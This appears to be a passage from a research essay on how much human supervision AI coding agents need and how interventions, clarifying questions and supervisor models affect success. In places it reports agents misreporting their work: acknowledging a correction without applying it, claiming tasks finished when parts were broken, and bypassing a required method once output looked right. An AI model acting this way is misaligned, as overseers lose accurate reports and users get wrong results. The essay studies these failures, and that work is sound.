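An unaided success rate can also understate how often the agent would succeed alone. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks. The agent finishes 35 without help, and people intervene in 40 others, 15 of which it would have got right anyway. The unaided success rate is 35%, but the agent would have succeeded at 50% working alone. Unnecessary interventions may explain some of the gap between OpenAI's horizons and METR's chart. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap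 widened from June to October.

The same problem affects OpenAI's success rates for August 1 to October 18, which were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate. But that 75% may include tasks the agent finished with a researcher's help, which would be successes for the two working together.

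OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise since March. For example, if researchers had delegated only serving code in March, and 39% of their delegated tasks were monitoring by October, overall success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement on either kind of task. The real shift was surely less extreme, but the September report found that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January.

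Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by how long they would take a human. This measure comes closer than OpenAI's unaided success rate to capturing what people and agents do together, but it doesn't show how much supervision the work needed.

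### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff intervened less often as Claude improved. The company's February 2026 study found that they intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged which ones had succeeded.

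The simplest explanation is that newer models made fewer mistakes. If each intervention dealt with one mistake and the tasks stayed the same, the hazard rate fell by 39% and the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.6. METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days would give a factor of about 1.9 over those four months, so better models could explain the whole drop in interventions, even if the staff were also giving Claude somewhat longer tasks.

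The data can't confirm this, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. So the staff may have intervened less on easy tasks and just as often on hard ones. They may also have learned to write better opening prompts, which would reduce the need for later corrections.

The drop in interventions also doesn't show that the earlier ones were useless. Success rose as interventions fell, but better models could have caused both changes. To estimate how much the interventions helped, Anthropic would need to know how the same model would have done on the same tasks without them.

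### What happens between a person's messages

Among Claude Code users in general, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

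Turn length is a weak measure of both ability and supervision. A more capable model may finish sooner, and people also use Claude Code for small requests that take little time however much they trust it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100. The study excludes automated uses of Claude Code, which make up a substantial share of its activity.

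Claude also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

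People therefore do much of their steering in ordinary prompts, when there is no error to correct. The 70% figure includes decisions that extend what the agent can do, such as whether to keep closed accounts, and decisions that do part of its job for it, such as how best to move the data.

#### More interruptions from experienced users

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, that share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

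Experienced users had fewer check-ins but intervened more often. New users see each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when they notice a problem. Part of this pattern comes from the product's default settings, which start everyone off approving each action.

A higher interruption rate per turn also doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, because people whose turns contain more work may still let the agent do more between interruptions. In the June study, each prompt led to about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If new and experienced Claude Code users differ by as much, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This calculation is only suggestive, because someone can be new to Claude Code and an expert in their field.

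### Corrections after the agent has stopped

Only about one in ten of users' objections to a coding agent's work are interruptions, going by the data in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the rate Anthropic found among new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they responded to its work with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

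Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, and half of all turns contained objections, which comes to about six objections per session. That is slightly more than the 5.4 interventions per session at Anthropic in August 2025, but the two studies may define interventions differently, and a few very long sessions can raise an average.

Most of these sessions seem to have ended well. An AI model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The average was 73.2, and when people rated a sample of 100 sessions, their average was 78.3. We would expect both frequent objections and good results if people usually find errors and agents can usually fix them. But many of the objections may have been about taste. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail.

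The average rating also depends on which sessions were recorded. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and never recorded, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6, or 51.2 if the share were 30%.

Some corrections don't appear in the conversation, because people can delete an agent's code by hand without telling the agent. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the version that users saved to their project, mainly because people chose not to keep the rest.

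Sessions in which both the person and the agent wrote code also looked more efficient. They cost a median of $0.92 per 100 saved lines and took 5.5 minutes, compared with $2.71 and 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. But the 100 lines include those the person typed, which add nothing to the AI bill, so the lower cost may come from people doing some of the agent's work. The minutes also don't include all the time people spent.

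The volunteers in SWE-chat had all installed a tool that publishes their sessions, and they worked on public projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a broader sample of 20,574 sessions. It combines an earlier set of SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 chat histories that developers had saved in public projects with a tool called SpecStory. Neither sample covers private company projects, where a mistake such as double billing could cost much more and people might check more carefully.

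### How helpful interventions can look harmful

With logs like these, it is tempting to compare the success rate of sessions that had interventions with the success rate of those that didn't. But people step in more often when the work is hard. Suppose the firm with the billing records looks back at 400 jobs it has given to agents, half of them easy and half hard. Its programmers intervened in 20 of the easy jobs and 160 of the hard ones, with these invented results:

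| Jobs | Succeeded without an intervention | Succeeded with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 162 of 180 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 8 of 40 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| All | 170 of 220 (77%) | 99 of 180 (55%) |

Interventions raised the success rate by 5 percentage points on easy jobs and by 30 points on hard ones. Yet in the bottom row they seem to lower it by 22 points, because most of the jobs with interventions were hard. A manager who saw only the bottom row might tell the programmers to stop intervening. If the jobs within each row were otherwise alike, the firm would then lose 49 of its 269 successes.

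The difficulty of a job is what statisticians call a confounder. It affects both whether someone intervenes and whether the job succeeds, so the two are linked even if the intervention does nothing.

There is good evidence that people step in more often when tasks are harder. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a check or a revision. Within the same kind of scientific task, they followed up more often when the request required more expertise. Anthropic also found that people interrupt Claude Code more often on complex tasks, and it suggests that experienced users may interrupt more partly because their tasks are harder.

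Confounding can also make human involvement look better than it is. Anthropic examined individual agent actions on its API and found human involvement in 87% of actions from very simple tasks and 67% of actions from highly complex ones. These are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. In these data, a raw comparison of outcomes with and without human involvement would credit people for results that came from having easier tasks. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what counts as involvement, because approvals may be more common on simple tasks and corrections more common on hard ones.

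People also step in because of how a particular run is going, so comparing runs with and without interventions can mislead even when the jobs are equally difficult. Suppose an agent attempts the same job 100 times. In 60 runs it makes an error that would make the run fail, and it completes the other 40 correctly. A programmer steps in after each error and saves 30 of those runs. Runs with an intervention then succeed 50% of the time and runs without one succeed 100% of the time, even though the programmer raised the number of successful runs from 40 to 70. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a drug goes mainly to the sickest patients, who may die more often than people who never took it even if the drug helps.

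Some interruptions end a session instead of correcting the agent. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was that the user had interrupted the agent and ended the session before it produced anything useful. A simple count combines these interruptions with those that help the agent recover, though only the latter can extend the length of tasks it can finish. A classifier may also record a failure when a user stops a run for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change of plan.

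Session length creates another bias. Users have more chances to intervene in a session with 20 turns than in one with two. If people quickly abandon hopeless jobs and persist with promising ones, longer sessions will contain both more interventions and more successes. Interventions would then appear to help even if they made no difference.

### Recovering from trouble

A fairer comparison would take sessions in which something had already gone wrong and look at how different people dealt with it. Anthropic's June study does part of this. In it, Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could still rate as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts if they gave precise instructions and caught its mistakes.

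A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Intermediate to expert users achieved at least partial success in 80–81% of these sessions, compared with 60% for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

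These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. They suggest the value of a check-in depends heavily on who is checking. In the model of checks and retries, an expert probably has a lower miss rate and gives corrections that make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Most of the benefit seems to come from basic competence, since the gap between intermediate users and experts was modest.

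But Claude's ratings of expertise may partly reflect the outcome. One sign Claude looked for was whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user. A programmer who spots the misread dates therefore looks more expert, and the same correction makes the session more likely to succeed. If that programmer had been distracted and missed the error, Claude might have rated them lower.

The definition of trouble causes a similar problem. It includes error messages and failed tests, but also repeated attempts and complaints from the user. Suppose an expert and a novice each have an agent that misreads the dates. The expert complains, so the session counts as troubled, and the agent fixes the error. The novice doesn't notice, so the session may count as an untroubled success even though the bills are wrong. Experts' troubled sessions would then include many errors that were easy to fix once noticed,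 while novices' would include mainly errors too obvious to miss. This could make experts look better at recovering from trouble than they are, while hiding some of their advantage in finding errors.

Researchers might still get a better estimate from existing logs by using differences in supervision that are unrelated to how the run is going. Suppose an agent makes the same kind of error on many jobs, sometimes just before the programmer's lunch break and sometimes just after. The programmer will take longer to find the errors made before lunch, for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the job. If those jobs fail more often or need more rework, the delay is probably the cause. Such a study would need timestamps, a reliable way to identify when each error occurred, and enough similar errors to compare. It would measure the benefit of checking sooner rather than the whole benefit of having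 a person involved.

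## What experiments show about asking, correcting and redirecting

People tend to step in when the work is hard, so usage logs can't show how the same tasks would have gone without them. An experiment can show this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without help. Most such experiments use a second AI model in place of the person. Most also test what happens when someone supplies a missing fact, which is easier to set up than a situation where someone has to notice a real mistake.

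### Questions from the agent

For *LHAW*, researchers at Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, created 285 incomplete tasks by taking tasks from three benchmarks and deleting one or two details from the instructions, such as which file to use. The agent could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had been given the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its best judgment on everything else.

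The table shows results for four models on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether an agent can pick and combine the right software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
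| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

For half of these tasks, the researchers deliberately removed a detail without which agents always failed, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the size of the drop. The recovery is more informative. With one or two questions per run, the models regained between 43% and 67% of the performance they had lost through the deletions.

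Results varied more on the other benchmarks. When repairing large code projects, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve, although it had started at 79%. On a set of office tasks, asking questions added only 4 to 7 points for each model, but the set was derived from just 13 original tasks.

An agent asks only if it notices that something is missing. The researchers found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could cause more trouble than deleting it, because agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing. The misread dates in the billing job are the same kind of error. The date 03/04/2026 looks complete, so an agent that reads it as March 4 has no reason to ask, and somebody has to check the work to find the mistake.

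### When a question is worth its cost

According to *LHAW*, an agent should ask when the expected gain from an answer exceeds the combined cost of interrupting the programmer, delaying the work and, if questions come too often, losing the programmer's trust:

$$P_{\text{wrong}} \times P_{\text{settled}} \times D > c_{\text{interruption}} + c_{\text{delay}} + c_{\text{trust}}$$

Here *P*<sub>wrong</sub> is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *P*<sub>settled</sub> is the chance that an answer would settle the matter, and *D* is the damage from a wrong guess. The researchers state the rule in words and leave quantifying the downsides to future work.

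Suppose the agent is 80% sure that some old invoices are in euros, and a wrong guess would cause $150 of rework. Asking the programmer costs $25, made up of $15 for the interruption, $5 for the delay and $5 for the firm's estimate of lost trust. If the programmer is certain to know the answer, asking saves an expected $30 (20% of $150), so the agent should ask. If the agent is 90% sure, asking saves only $15, so it should guess. It should also guess if it is 80% sure but one answer in five would leave the question unresolved, because the expected saving falls to $24.

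It isn't worth spending $25 to resolve one 10% doubt, but it is worth spending it to resolve two if the programmer can answer both at once. Agents should save up small questions and ask them together. Two of the 12 people who tried a Microsoft web agent for *Magentic-UI* (2025) said they would rather get several questions in one interruption. But the AI judge that graded questions for LHAW treated combining questions as a fault.

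Agents respond to hints about how much a question would burden the user. The Scale AI researchers told Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was very busy, and in others that the user was waiting to help. Without questions, the agent completed an average of 39.3% of each task.

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
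| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Across 300 runs, one percentage point equals three tasks. The busy user's 124 questions recovered about 50 tasks' worth of work, the next 62 about 20, and the last 80 only about seven. At $25 a question, the last 80 would pay off only if a finished task were worth at least about $290, compared with $62 for the first 124. The differences between the three conditions are rough because each was a separate set of runs, but the later questions clearly recovered much less work.

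Answers also help less when they come late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through its run. Clarifying the inputs, such as which data to use, kept its value until about halfway. After that, any clarification left the agent worse off than if it had never asked. If the same fractions held for the 16-hour billing job, the agent would need to clarify what the new database is for within the first hour and a half, but could ask about a missing file until about hour eight.

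In a long task, the damage from a wrong guess grows as the agent builds on it, and a late answer can prevent only the damage still to come. The rule above leaves this out because it treats each question as a separate decision. Zhou and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on when software should interrupt its user.

### Help that turns into doing the work

Microsoft's researchers also tested their web agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Running on GPT-4o, the agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself. The researchers added a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which could read a human-written plan for solving each question. Accuracy rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each of those.

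The simulated user did more than answer questions. It also commented on the agent's plan and gave the final answer whenever the agent failed to, which happened in 18% of tasks. If all those answers were right, they account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the user answering in the agent's place rather than helping the agent finish more tasks itself. A different simulated user, which had no plan to read but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, raised accuracy to 42.6%.

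### Corrections the agent did not ask for

*When Users Change Their Mind* tests people who speak up without being asked. Its 165 tasks take place on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each request so that it lacked a needed detail, contained a wrong one, or included an unwanted one. Partway through the run, a scripted message then put the request right. For comparison, the researchers also ran the agent without the message but still graded it on the corrected request. The results for Opus 4.5 as the agent were:

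| What the message did | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Added a missing detail | 13% | 55% |
| Corrected a wrong detail | 2% | 54% |
| Removed an unwanted detail | 30% | 52% |

The gains are large by design, because without the message the agent was working on the wrong request. But the experiment does show that a good agent can change direction midway and still finish about half of these tasks. Redirection also rarely did harm. In the runs that added a detail, each of the six models failed at most five tasks that it had completed without the message.

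An agent can acknowledge a correction without applying it. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from a different place, Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the website's form, so it answered for the wrong route. A programmer who reads only the agent's reply could miss this error. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated the route.

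In another test, the original request had several faults and each message fixed one. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate did not improve with the third message. Each message also added new information, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more frequent check-ins.

The timing results conflict with those of Gulati and colleagues. Opus 4.5 did better when the message came 80% of the way through the original run (57%) than 20% of the way through (47%). Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with late messages. One possible reason is that these tasks allow only about 30 steps and many involve looking something up, so starting over loses little work. Results for the other models are inconclusive, partly because the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four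 points, which is probably a copying error.

#### The same information, given at the start

If these gains come from information, giving complete instructions at the start should work as well as a conversation. *RealCLI* (2026) compares the two on the same command-line tasks. Overall pass rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points, without the large drop seen in earlier models in multi-turn conversation. But the interactive runs took a median of 1.4 to 3.6 times as many tool calls, depending on the model.

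The outcome changed in 36.5% of matched trials, almost equally often for better and for worse. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In practice, people who already know what the agent needs should write it down at the start. Check-ins are worth the effort when they address things nobody could have written down beforehand, such as which mistakes the agent would make.

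### Working side by side

Preferences are also hard to write down in advance, because people often discover them when they see a draft. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on planning trips, analysing tables of data and writing the related-work sections of research papers. A lone agent received only the opening request, while a collaborative agent could also exchange messages with a user, and both the agent and the user could edit the work.

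When GPT-4o played the user, collaborating agents produced better results but finished fewer tasks, because the agent and user often ran out of steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, collaboration raised the average quality of finished travel plans from 0.577 to 0.653 out of 1, but the share of plans finished fell from 99% to 68%. With unfinished plans counted as zero, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Adding a planning stage, in which the agent first decided whether to act, speak or wait, raised that average to 0.64. With GPT-4o as the agent, collaboration still scored slightly lower than working alone, even with the planning stage.

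Real people did better, finishing every task in 150 sessions in which 99 of them worked with a GPT-4o agent. They preferred the joint result to the agent's solo work for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. These rates probably overstate the benefit of collaboration, because people were comparing work they had helped shape with work by an agent that had not been given their preferences. They also did some of the work themselves. Between 21% and 32% of their actions directly changed the work or its tools, and the rest were mostly messages.

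A smaller experiment used the same agent throughout and changed only the rule for who could act when. Professional travel planners and data analysts tried one version in which they and the agent had to take turns, and another in which either could act at any time. They preferred the version without turns in 70% of comparisons. The travel plans were of similar quality, scoring 0.84 without turns and 0.81 with them.

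#### Learning when to call a person

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, trained a small model to decide before each step whether the agent or a person should take it. Their method, ReHAC, rewards the model for the final result and subtracts a fixed penalty for each human step. In most tests, GPT-4 stood in for the person and the weaker GPT-3.5 was the agent.

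The table gives results for 100 database queries. The number of human steps depends on the penalty for each one, which was 8 points on a 100-point scale.

| Who took the steps | Human steps per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0 | 53 |
| Agent asked to judge when to call a person | 0.6 | 59 |
| ReHAC | 0.2 | 62 |
| Agent or person at random | 2.7 | 66 |
| Person only | 4.9 | 73 |

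About one human step in every four tasks gave nearly half the benefit of having the "person" do everything. Questions that required searching Wikipedia needed more frequent help. ReHAC raised the score on these questions from 22 to 47, but it called the person for about two steps per question, when the person alone needed only about four. A small amount of help improves results more when a task depends on one hard step than when most of its steps are hard.

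With only 100 queries, a nine-point gain could be partly luck. ReHAC also has the person take the step instead of explaining it, which counts as replacement under the definition of effective horizon. The Wikipedia test did include real people, 14 graduate students who made the training data and could look at GPT-4's answers as they worked. With the penalty for human steps included, the mixed teams scored higher than either people or agents alone.

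### Supervisors that are also AI models

Besides playing the user in experiments, a model might supervise agents in ordinary work. *PILOT in the Loop* (2026) describes a system in which a supervisor model stays connected to one or more worker agents. A worker can report progress and carry on, or ask a question and wait. The supervisor can answer, send new directions that take effect on the worker's next turn, or stop the run. It also gets an alert when a worker goes quiet.

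Two runs succeeded after the supervisor intervened. On a hard task about splitting a neural network's calculations across several processors, the worker had each processor add a correction term before combining the results, so the total included the term several times. The supervisor noticed and told the worker to add it once, at the end. On another task, the worker had spent over 20 minutes fine-tuning a losing strategy for a programming game when the supervisor told it to find a published program and adapt that.

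PILOT extends a coding agent called Pi. On 89 command-line tasks, it raised Pi's pass rate from 65.7% to 71.9% with the model GLM-5.1, and from 66.9% to 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6. The same model served as both supervisor and worker. PILOT also beat Pi on a set of long code repairs, but with Kimi-K2.6 it did slightly worse than Pi on repairs spanning several programming languages.

The researchers then read the successful command-line runs to see where steering had helped. It had helped in none of the successes on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it had helped in 6% of successes with GLM-5.1 and 20% with Kimi-K2.6. Across all tasks, it had helped in only 2.3% of GLM-5.1's successes, which account for less than two percentage points of the pass rate. Steering therefore can't explain most of that model's six-point gain. The rest may come from giving workers a clean context, running more than one worker,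 or chance.

A stricter form of supervision puts a check after every piece of work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a manager sets one subtask, a fresh agent does it, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager records the subtask as complete only if the auditor has found evidence that it is. With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the pass rate on 114 computer tasks rose from 51.8% to 80.7%, and the system used 2.3 times the usual number of tokens (the units in which models read and write text).

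In one of those tasks, a lone agent had to restyle a document's headings. It stopped when they looked right, but it had bypassed the method the instructions required, and it scored zero. With a manager and auditor, the agent used that method, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the underlying file, and the score was 0.89. The gains were smaller where a single step was too hard for the model. As Ma and colleagues point out, an auditor can detect a wrong result but can't supply an ability the model lacks.

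#### What still has to come from a person

A supervisor model can divide the billing job, catch some errors and order retries. But it can't get the old database's password unless someone has stored it, can't determine whether the firm wants to keep closed accounts, and has no authority of its own to approve deleting customers. In the system that Ma and colleagues built, the manager therefore stops and asks the user when it needs information or authorization that only the user can give.

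The reasons for stops and interruptions that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code give a rough idea of how much help falls on each side.

| Recorded reason | Share | Could a supervisor model handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude stopped to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | If the choice is technical, not one of preference |
| Claude stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Often, with access to the same systems |
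| Claude stopped to clarify a request, get credentials or get approval | 36% | Only if a person has supplied these in advance |
| A person interrupted to give context or corrections | 32% | Corrections sometimes, private context no |
| A person interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Usually |
| A person interrupted to change the requirements | 5% | No |

The last column is an untested judgment about each category. The interruptions for context or corrections are the hardest to divide, because they cover both facts that only the user knows and mistakes that any competent reviewer could see. Even so, more than a third of Claude's stops were for something that has to come from a person.

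Firms can move some of this work to the start. The programmer could write down that the customers are European, list the firm's preferences, and authorize the supervisor to approve deletions below a certain number. That reduces later interruptions, but someone still has to think of the right facts and rules in advance. A supervisor running on the same model as the worker may also miss the same things the worker does.

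### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have varied how often a person checks an agent and plotted success against task length. A few come close. Zhou and colleagues varied the spacing of checks, but only on short tasks. ReHAC varies how much of the work a person does, but doesn't separate long tasks from short ones.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures how success changes with task length for assistants that work interactively. Eight models attempted 120 tasks in six families, and success fell by 43 percentage points between the shortest and longest tasks in a family. Length therefore still matters when assistants can interact. But the experiment didn't vary the amount of help, so it can't show whether success would have fallen more steeply without it. It also measures length by the number of actions in a reference solution, not by how long the task takes a person.

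Simulated users make experiments like these affordable, and in some respects they are good substitutes for real users. Shao and colleagues found that the types of failure common with simulated users were mostly common with real ones too (rank correlation 0.80). Feng and colleagues found that their methods generally ranked in the same order whether GPT-4 or a real person provided the help.

Simulated users are much less suitable for measuring how much time and effort help takes. They answer at once, so the agent never has to wait. They usually know the answer, because the researchers have given them the deleted instructions or a plan for solving the task. They also never tire or lose patience, so they answer later questions as carefully as the first. On the other hand, the simulated users in LHAW and Magentic-UI spoke only when the agent gave them a chance to, whereas a real person can notice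 a problem and speak up at any time.

Real people may also notice a problem and let it pass. In the 12-person study for *Magentic-UI*, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided it was "probably good enough". Another realized that the agent wasn't using the official website to look up aquarium prices, but chose to trust the result anyway.

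## Human attention as the limit

Using an agent to complete a 16-hour job gains little if a person spends 12 hours supervising it. Better agents need fewer corrections, but METR warns in its January 2026 notes on time horizons that halving the number of interventions need not halve the human labour, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

Suppose the programmer corrects an older agent ten times during the billing job and each correction takes five minutes, for a total of 50 minutes. A newer agent needs only five corrections, but each takes fifteen minutes, so the programmer spends 75 minutes correcting it, 50% more than with the older agent.

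The total time people spend correcting an agent on a given job can't rise just because better agents stop making the easy mistakes first. Suppose an older agent needed ten corrections, eight taking three minutes each and two taking thirteen. If a newer agent avoids five of the easy mistakes, the average correction rises from five minutes to seven, but the total falls from 50 minutes to 35. For the total to rise, the newer agent's mistakes must include some that take longer to correct than the old ones did. That is plausible if the agent builds more on each mistake before anyone notices, or if a person who seldom steps in has lost track of the work.

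METR's warning is a judgment, and counting interventions can't test it because counts leave out how long each intervention takes. For example, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but the time staff spent intervening per session fell only if the average intervention became less than 64% longer.

### What to time

Corrections are also only part of the human time. A full account of the billing job might look like this, with invented figures:

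| Activity | Example | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describing the databases and answering questions | 20 |
| Waiting | Watching a step too short to start anything else | 15 |
| Reading | Going through the agent's reports and code | 35 |
| Checking | Comparing trial bills with the old ones | 40 |
| Repairing | Explaining the date error and restoring a backup | 15 |
| Returning to one's own work | Picking up an interrupted task five times | 25 |

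The total is two and a half hours, or about nine minutes per hour of task length. Only the prompting and part of the repairing would appear in a log of typed messages. Watching an agent also takes time but leaves no messages. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which analyses developers' discussions of coding agents, describes people skimming an agent's conversation to check whether the agent is drifting from the plan, and one developer who built monitors to detect stuck agents.

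### Estimates from transcripts and trials

METR tried to measure how much time its staff spent working with Claude Code, using their transcripts. For each of seven people, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the person spent. It measured the time spent by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. This method counts a one-word reply as ten minutes and may leave out 40 minutes of silent reading.

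The resulting ratios ran from about 1.5 to 13, or about 40 to 5 minutes of human time per hour of unassisted work. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. If a person typed for one hour and read silently for another, an apparent tenfold saving would really be fivefold. Some of the work also had little value. In a small sample from one staff member, about 47% of the estimated unassisted time was for work they would not have done without AI.

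Randomised trials avoid having to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's first trial found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) reports that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the estimates mean the developers still spent 49 and 58 minutes, respectively, on work that would have taken them an hour without AI. That would be far too much to fit the premise that the work needs only a modest amount of human time.

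METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore excluded many of the tasks on which agents would have saved the most time. The developers were also working on their own projects, where they were probably much faster without AI than the outsiders whose times METR uses to measure task length.

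People's own estimates are higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, so that an hour of unassisted work took 20 minutes. The median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Some of the extra tasks may not matter much, and people may misjudge their speed. Developers in the first trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

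Records of finished code also show large gains, but they contain little information about supervision. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long each accepted change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work. The changes don't show whether the contributors spent one hour or ten supervising on those days. Epoch AI regards the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

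A large increase in code can also mean a smaller increase in finished work, since somebody still has to do everything else. Kwa (2026) considers Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and AI multiplies their code by *M* without helping with anything else, a standard economic model gives the increase in their total output as

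$$U = M^{\beta}$$

When *β* is one half, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Wordier or less useful code would lower that figure. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

In these studies, estimates of human time range from five minutes to nearly an hour per hour of unassisted work. The lowest figures come from tasks that people chose to give to agents, and the highest from a trial that was missing many such tasks. The premise probably holds for suitable work, at least if the person doesn't have to read everything closely.

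### Why the miss rate can rise

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written the most demanding part of supervision, with 59% rating it very or extremely demanding. Most (83%) said the agents reduced their workload, but half of all respondents both said this and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The agents' work also needed checking, as 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

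A person can save time by reading less, but will then miss more errors. Suppose the programmer has an hour a day for reviewing and receives ten pieces of work, so each gets six minutes. If every minute of reading has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found, and the miss rate is 10% after six minutes, then it is √0.1, or about 32%, after three. Doubling the number of pieces would therefore roughly triple the miss rate and, for an agent with a two-hour horizon, lower the ceiling on the pair's horizon from 20 hours to about six.

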